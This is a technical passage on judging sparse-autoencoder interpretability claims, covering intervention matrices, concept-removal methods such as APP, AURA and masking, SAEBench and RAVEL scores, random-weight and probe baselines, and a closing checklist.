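Some side effects of steering may come from the model rather than the SAE. If a model has learned that scientific texts often use the passive voice, steering it towards science should make the passive more likely even if the latent represents only the domain. To check, one can also steer with the average difference in activations between sentences that differ only in domain. A side effect that appears with both directions probably comes from the model's associations.

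#### Reading an intervention matrix

A table with one row per intervention and one column per concept shows how each intervention affects its target and the other concepts. Suppose a model classifies news texts, and we set the best latent for each of three topics to zero in turn. The entries are invented and give the percentage points of accuracy lost on texts about each topic. "Difference" is the loss on the target minus the average loss on the other topics, and "ratio" is the loss on the target divided by the sum of the other losses.

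| Latent removed | Sports | Business | Politics | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 40 | 2 | 3 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Business | 4 | 30 | 24 | 16.0 | 1.1 |
| Politics | 1 | 3 | 5 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and the off-diagonal entries are side effects. Removing the sports latent works well. Removing the business latent harms politics almost as much as business. Removing the politics latent has few side effects, but only because it does very little overall. The politics latent still scores higher than the business latent on the ratio but far lower on the difference, so neither number can replace the matrix.

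In the politics column, accuracy falls by 24 points without the business latent but by only 5 without the politics latent. Much of what the model uses to recognize politics is therefore in the business latent, and the politics row alone would not show this.

The matrix needs a control row for removing a random latent that is about as active as the others. If removing that latent lowers the score on every topic by 4 points, the politics latent has no demonstrable effect. The matrix should also be accompanied by a measure of general damage, such as perplexity (how poorly the model predicts ordinary text).

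#### Removing a concept in whole or in part

Fereidouni and colleagues used the "difference" score to compare ways of removing a concept from Gemma-2-2B. Full masking sets every latent that is highly active on the concept to zero. Partial methods take the latent's value into account. Range masking, for example, suppresses a latent only when its value is within 2.5 standard deviations of its average on the concept. AURA, an earlier method, weakens each latent by a fixed factor that depends on how well that latent detects the concept.

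Their own method, attenuation by posterior probability (APP), scales each value by its own factor. It treats all concepts as equally likely and estimates the probability π that a value came from the target concept. If the value is within the same 2.5 standard deviations, APP multiplies it by 1 − π. Otherwise, it leaves the value unchanged. Suppose the target concept is sports, and a latent's value has a density of 0.4 on sports texts, 0.1 on business texts and almost zero on two other topics. Then π is 0.8, and APP reduces the value to a fifth. APP can also weaken latents that don't distinguish the target from other concepts. A latent that behaves identically on all four topics has a π of 0.25 and loses a quarter of its value.

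The table shows results for neurons and for an SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 93. Each cell gives the difference score in percentage points, followed by the increase in perplexity:

| Units | Method | News topics | Parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Full masking | 9.6; +16.9 | 11.5; +22.9 |
| Neurons | APP | 34.7; +0.39 | 22.4; +0.57 |
| SAE latents | Full masking | 60.2; +4.76 | 0; +1.71 |
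| SAE latents | Range masking | 58.7; +0.54 | 5.2; +0.74 |
| SAE latents | AURA | 57.7; +0.59 | 40.6; +0.36 |
| SAE latents | APP | 60.1; +0.23 | 30.2; +0.34 |

Across all datasets and Gemma SAEs, APP was more selective with latents than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, while full masking was more selective with latents in only 19. So the SAEs' advantage depends on the intervention, which makes sense if many latents fire for several concepts but at different activation values.

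The difference score of zero for parts of speech means that full masking hurt the target and the other concepts equally, but the score doesn't show whether the damage was slight or total. For news topics, full masking had the best accuracy difference in the table, but the model's confidence fell by almost the same amount on every topic.

APP raised perplexity least in every Gemma setting. But weaker interventions tend to do less damage, so a fair comparison has to hold the amount of removal constant. For parts of speech, AURA removed the concept more selectively than APP at nearly the same perplexity.

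### Outside benchmarks

Benchmarks by other researchers have the advantage that the people proposing a loss did not choose the concepts. SAEBench contains several tests that bear on separation. Ghosh and colleagues used all four of the following, and Korznikov and colleagues used the first and the last:

- Sparse probing predicts a concept from one latent or a few, so it measures detection.
- Spurious correlation removal starts from a classifier that relies on the wrong concept. If positive reviews in its training data were mostly about books, it may have learned to detect books. Removing the latents for books should make it judge sentiment instead.
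- Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks whether the probe for that class suffers while the others do not. It produces a matrix like the one above, with probes in place of the model's output.
- RAVEL changes one attribute of an entity. It moves latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris", so that the model places Paris in Japan but still answers that its inhabitants speak French.

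RAVEL's score averages two parts, one for changing the intended attribute and one for preserving the others. An intervention that does nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5, so a score of 0.51 is no evidence of control.

Small gains on these tests mean little without results from several seeds. Korznikov and colleagues trained the same BatchTopK SAE three times and found a standard deviation of 0.05 in its RAVEL score. *SynthSAEBench* also reports that sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation are too noisy to show small differences between SAE designs. Scores on targeted probe perturbation hardly changed when Ghosh and colleagues cut the training data from 500 million activations to 5 million.

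Zhang and Wang object that such collections of tests lack a common goal. They propose that latents should serve as a set of units for explaining a model's behaviour, and derive five criteria from this goal: each latent should represent only one concept, no two latents should represent the same concept, the dictionary should cover all concepts, no latent should be dead, and few latents should be active on any given input. They regard these criteria as necessary but not sufficient for causal claims, which also depend on how later layers use a latent.

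Zhang and Wang's most useful proposal is to weight each latent by its dominance when averaging scores. They define dominance as the latent's share of the sum of all latent values on an input. Most benchmarks weight every latent equally, although a few latents account for much of the total activation. Across the SAEs Zhang and Wang evaluated, the ten most frequently active latents had a median combined dominance of 7.8%, and more than 30% in some SAEs. If those ten latents were completely polysemantic and the other 16,000 perfect, the ordinary average would be 0.999, while the weighted average would be about 0.92.

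The dominant latents were less interpretable than the rest and more often had near-duplicates with almost the same decoder direction. When training a separation loss, this is a reason to check the latents that dominate on texts about the target, even if others have a better F1. A search for near-duplicates will not find everything, because a concept can also be spread over latents with quite different directions.

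### Baselines

A high score may be easy to reach. Comparing against an ordinary SAE shows what the extra loss contributes, but simpler baselines are needed to test whether the SAE itself contributes anything.

#### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs in which some weights never learn. In one version the decoder directions stay at random values, and in another the encoder weights do. A third, the "soft-frozen" decoder, may change its directions but has to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs of Gemma-2-2B at layer 12, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160:

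| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions were nearly as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the frozen SAEs match fully trained ones, and that current metrics aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful latents.

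The probing results support this conclusion best. A single latent from a random encoder predicted concepts with an accuracy of 0.64, where guessing would give 0.50. Testing on held-out data does not remove this effect, because some of the 73,728 random directions do correlate with a given concept and still correlate with it on new texts. Only a random baseline shows how much of a latent's accuracy comes from the size of the dictionary.

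But the claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. The paper's main comparison picks the best baseline separately for each metric, and no single baseline in the table matches the trained SAE on all of them. In the paper's own significance tests, the fully trained SAE was better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL. At layer 19 of Gemma, all versions had RAVEL scores between 0.49 and 0.51, about the 0.5 that an intervention with no effect would get. At layer 12, the frozen decoder scored 0.55, and its gain over 0.5 was about a quarter of the trained SAE's.

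A soft-frozen latent can also point quite clearly towards a concept, so the soft-frozen decoder's good RAVEL score does not show that random directions are enough. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

For a loss with concept labels, the frozen decoder is the most informative of these controls. The label loss trains the encoder, so a slot with a random decoder direction should detect its concept almost as well as a normal slot. But the random slot should be useless for steering, because its direction is unrelated to the concept. If the two slots have the same F1, then F1 doesn't measure anything about the decoder. If they also steer equally well, something is wrong with the steering test.

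#### Probes, differences of means and neurons

For a concept with labels, the natural baselines are a linear probe for detection and the difference of means, as in DiffVec, for steering. Mueller and colleagues cite benchmarks in which SAEs generally performed worse than these baselines, and they recommend supervised methods when the concept is already known.

The model's own neurons are a baseline for testing whether a learned dictionary helps. They did worse than SAEs in the tests by Mueller and colleagues and in the removal experiments by Fereidouni and colleagues. A fair comparison should use the neuron that performs best on validation data. It should also tune that neuron's threshold, because neurons have small values on most inputs.

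#### The argument from discovery

Defenders of SAEs reply that probes are the wrong comparison, because a probe can't discover a concept that nobody has labelled. This is a good defence of ordinary SAEs, which may be worth using even if every latent is a mediocre classifier.

The appeal to discovery does not justify a concept slot, which has to outperform the probe or the difference of means at something, such as steering with fewer side effects. The same applies to contrastive training on a known list of authors. A paper that appeals to discovery has to show that the extra loss left the rest of the dictionary at least as good as in an ordinary SAE.

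Most tests on hidden concepts are easier than real discovery because they use labels to find the matching latent. Picking the best of 65,536 latents this way is a supervised search, and in real discovery no such labels exist. A stricter test would give the latents and their most activating inputs to people who don't know the hidden concepts, and count how many of these concepts they describe. Such a test is most important for losses that don't use labels, such as temporal losses or penalties on the dictionary, because discovery is their main advantage over a probe.

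### A checklist for judging a claim

A paper can still support a narrower claim if the answer to several of these questions is no. The right-hand column gives the explanation that each "no" leaves open.

| Question | If not |
|---|---|
| Does the score measure the kind of separation that the paper claims? | The latent may detect the concept without being selective, or the reverse |
| Did the ordinary SAE have the same data, width, L0 and training time? | The gain may come from sparsity or longer training |
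| Did the researchers choose the latents on one set of sources and score them on another? | The latent may have memorized its sources or won by luck |
| Do the negatives include related concepts and texts of the same format? | The latent may detect a companion of the concept |
| Is the gain larger than the spread across at least three seeds? | It may be noise |
| Does the concept's latent recur across seeds with a similar decoder direction? | The latent may be an accident of one run |
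| Does the paper report intended and unintended effects of an intervention, at a stated strength? | The model may not use the latent, or may use it for several concepts |
| Does changing a random, equally active latent have less effect? | The effect may be general damage |
| Does the SAE beat versions with random parts on the same metric? | The size of the dictionary may explain the score |
| For known concepts, does it beat a probe at detection or a difference of means at steering? | The SAE may be unnecessary |
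| For claims about discovery, did hidden concepts improve too? | The SAE may have learned only its labels |
| Does the paper report what got worse, including reconstruction and rare concepts? | Other latents may have paid for the gain |
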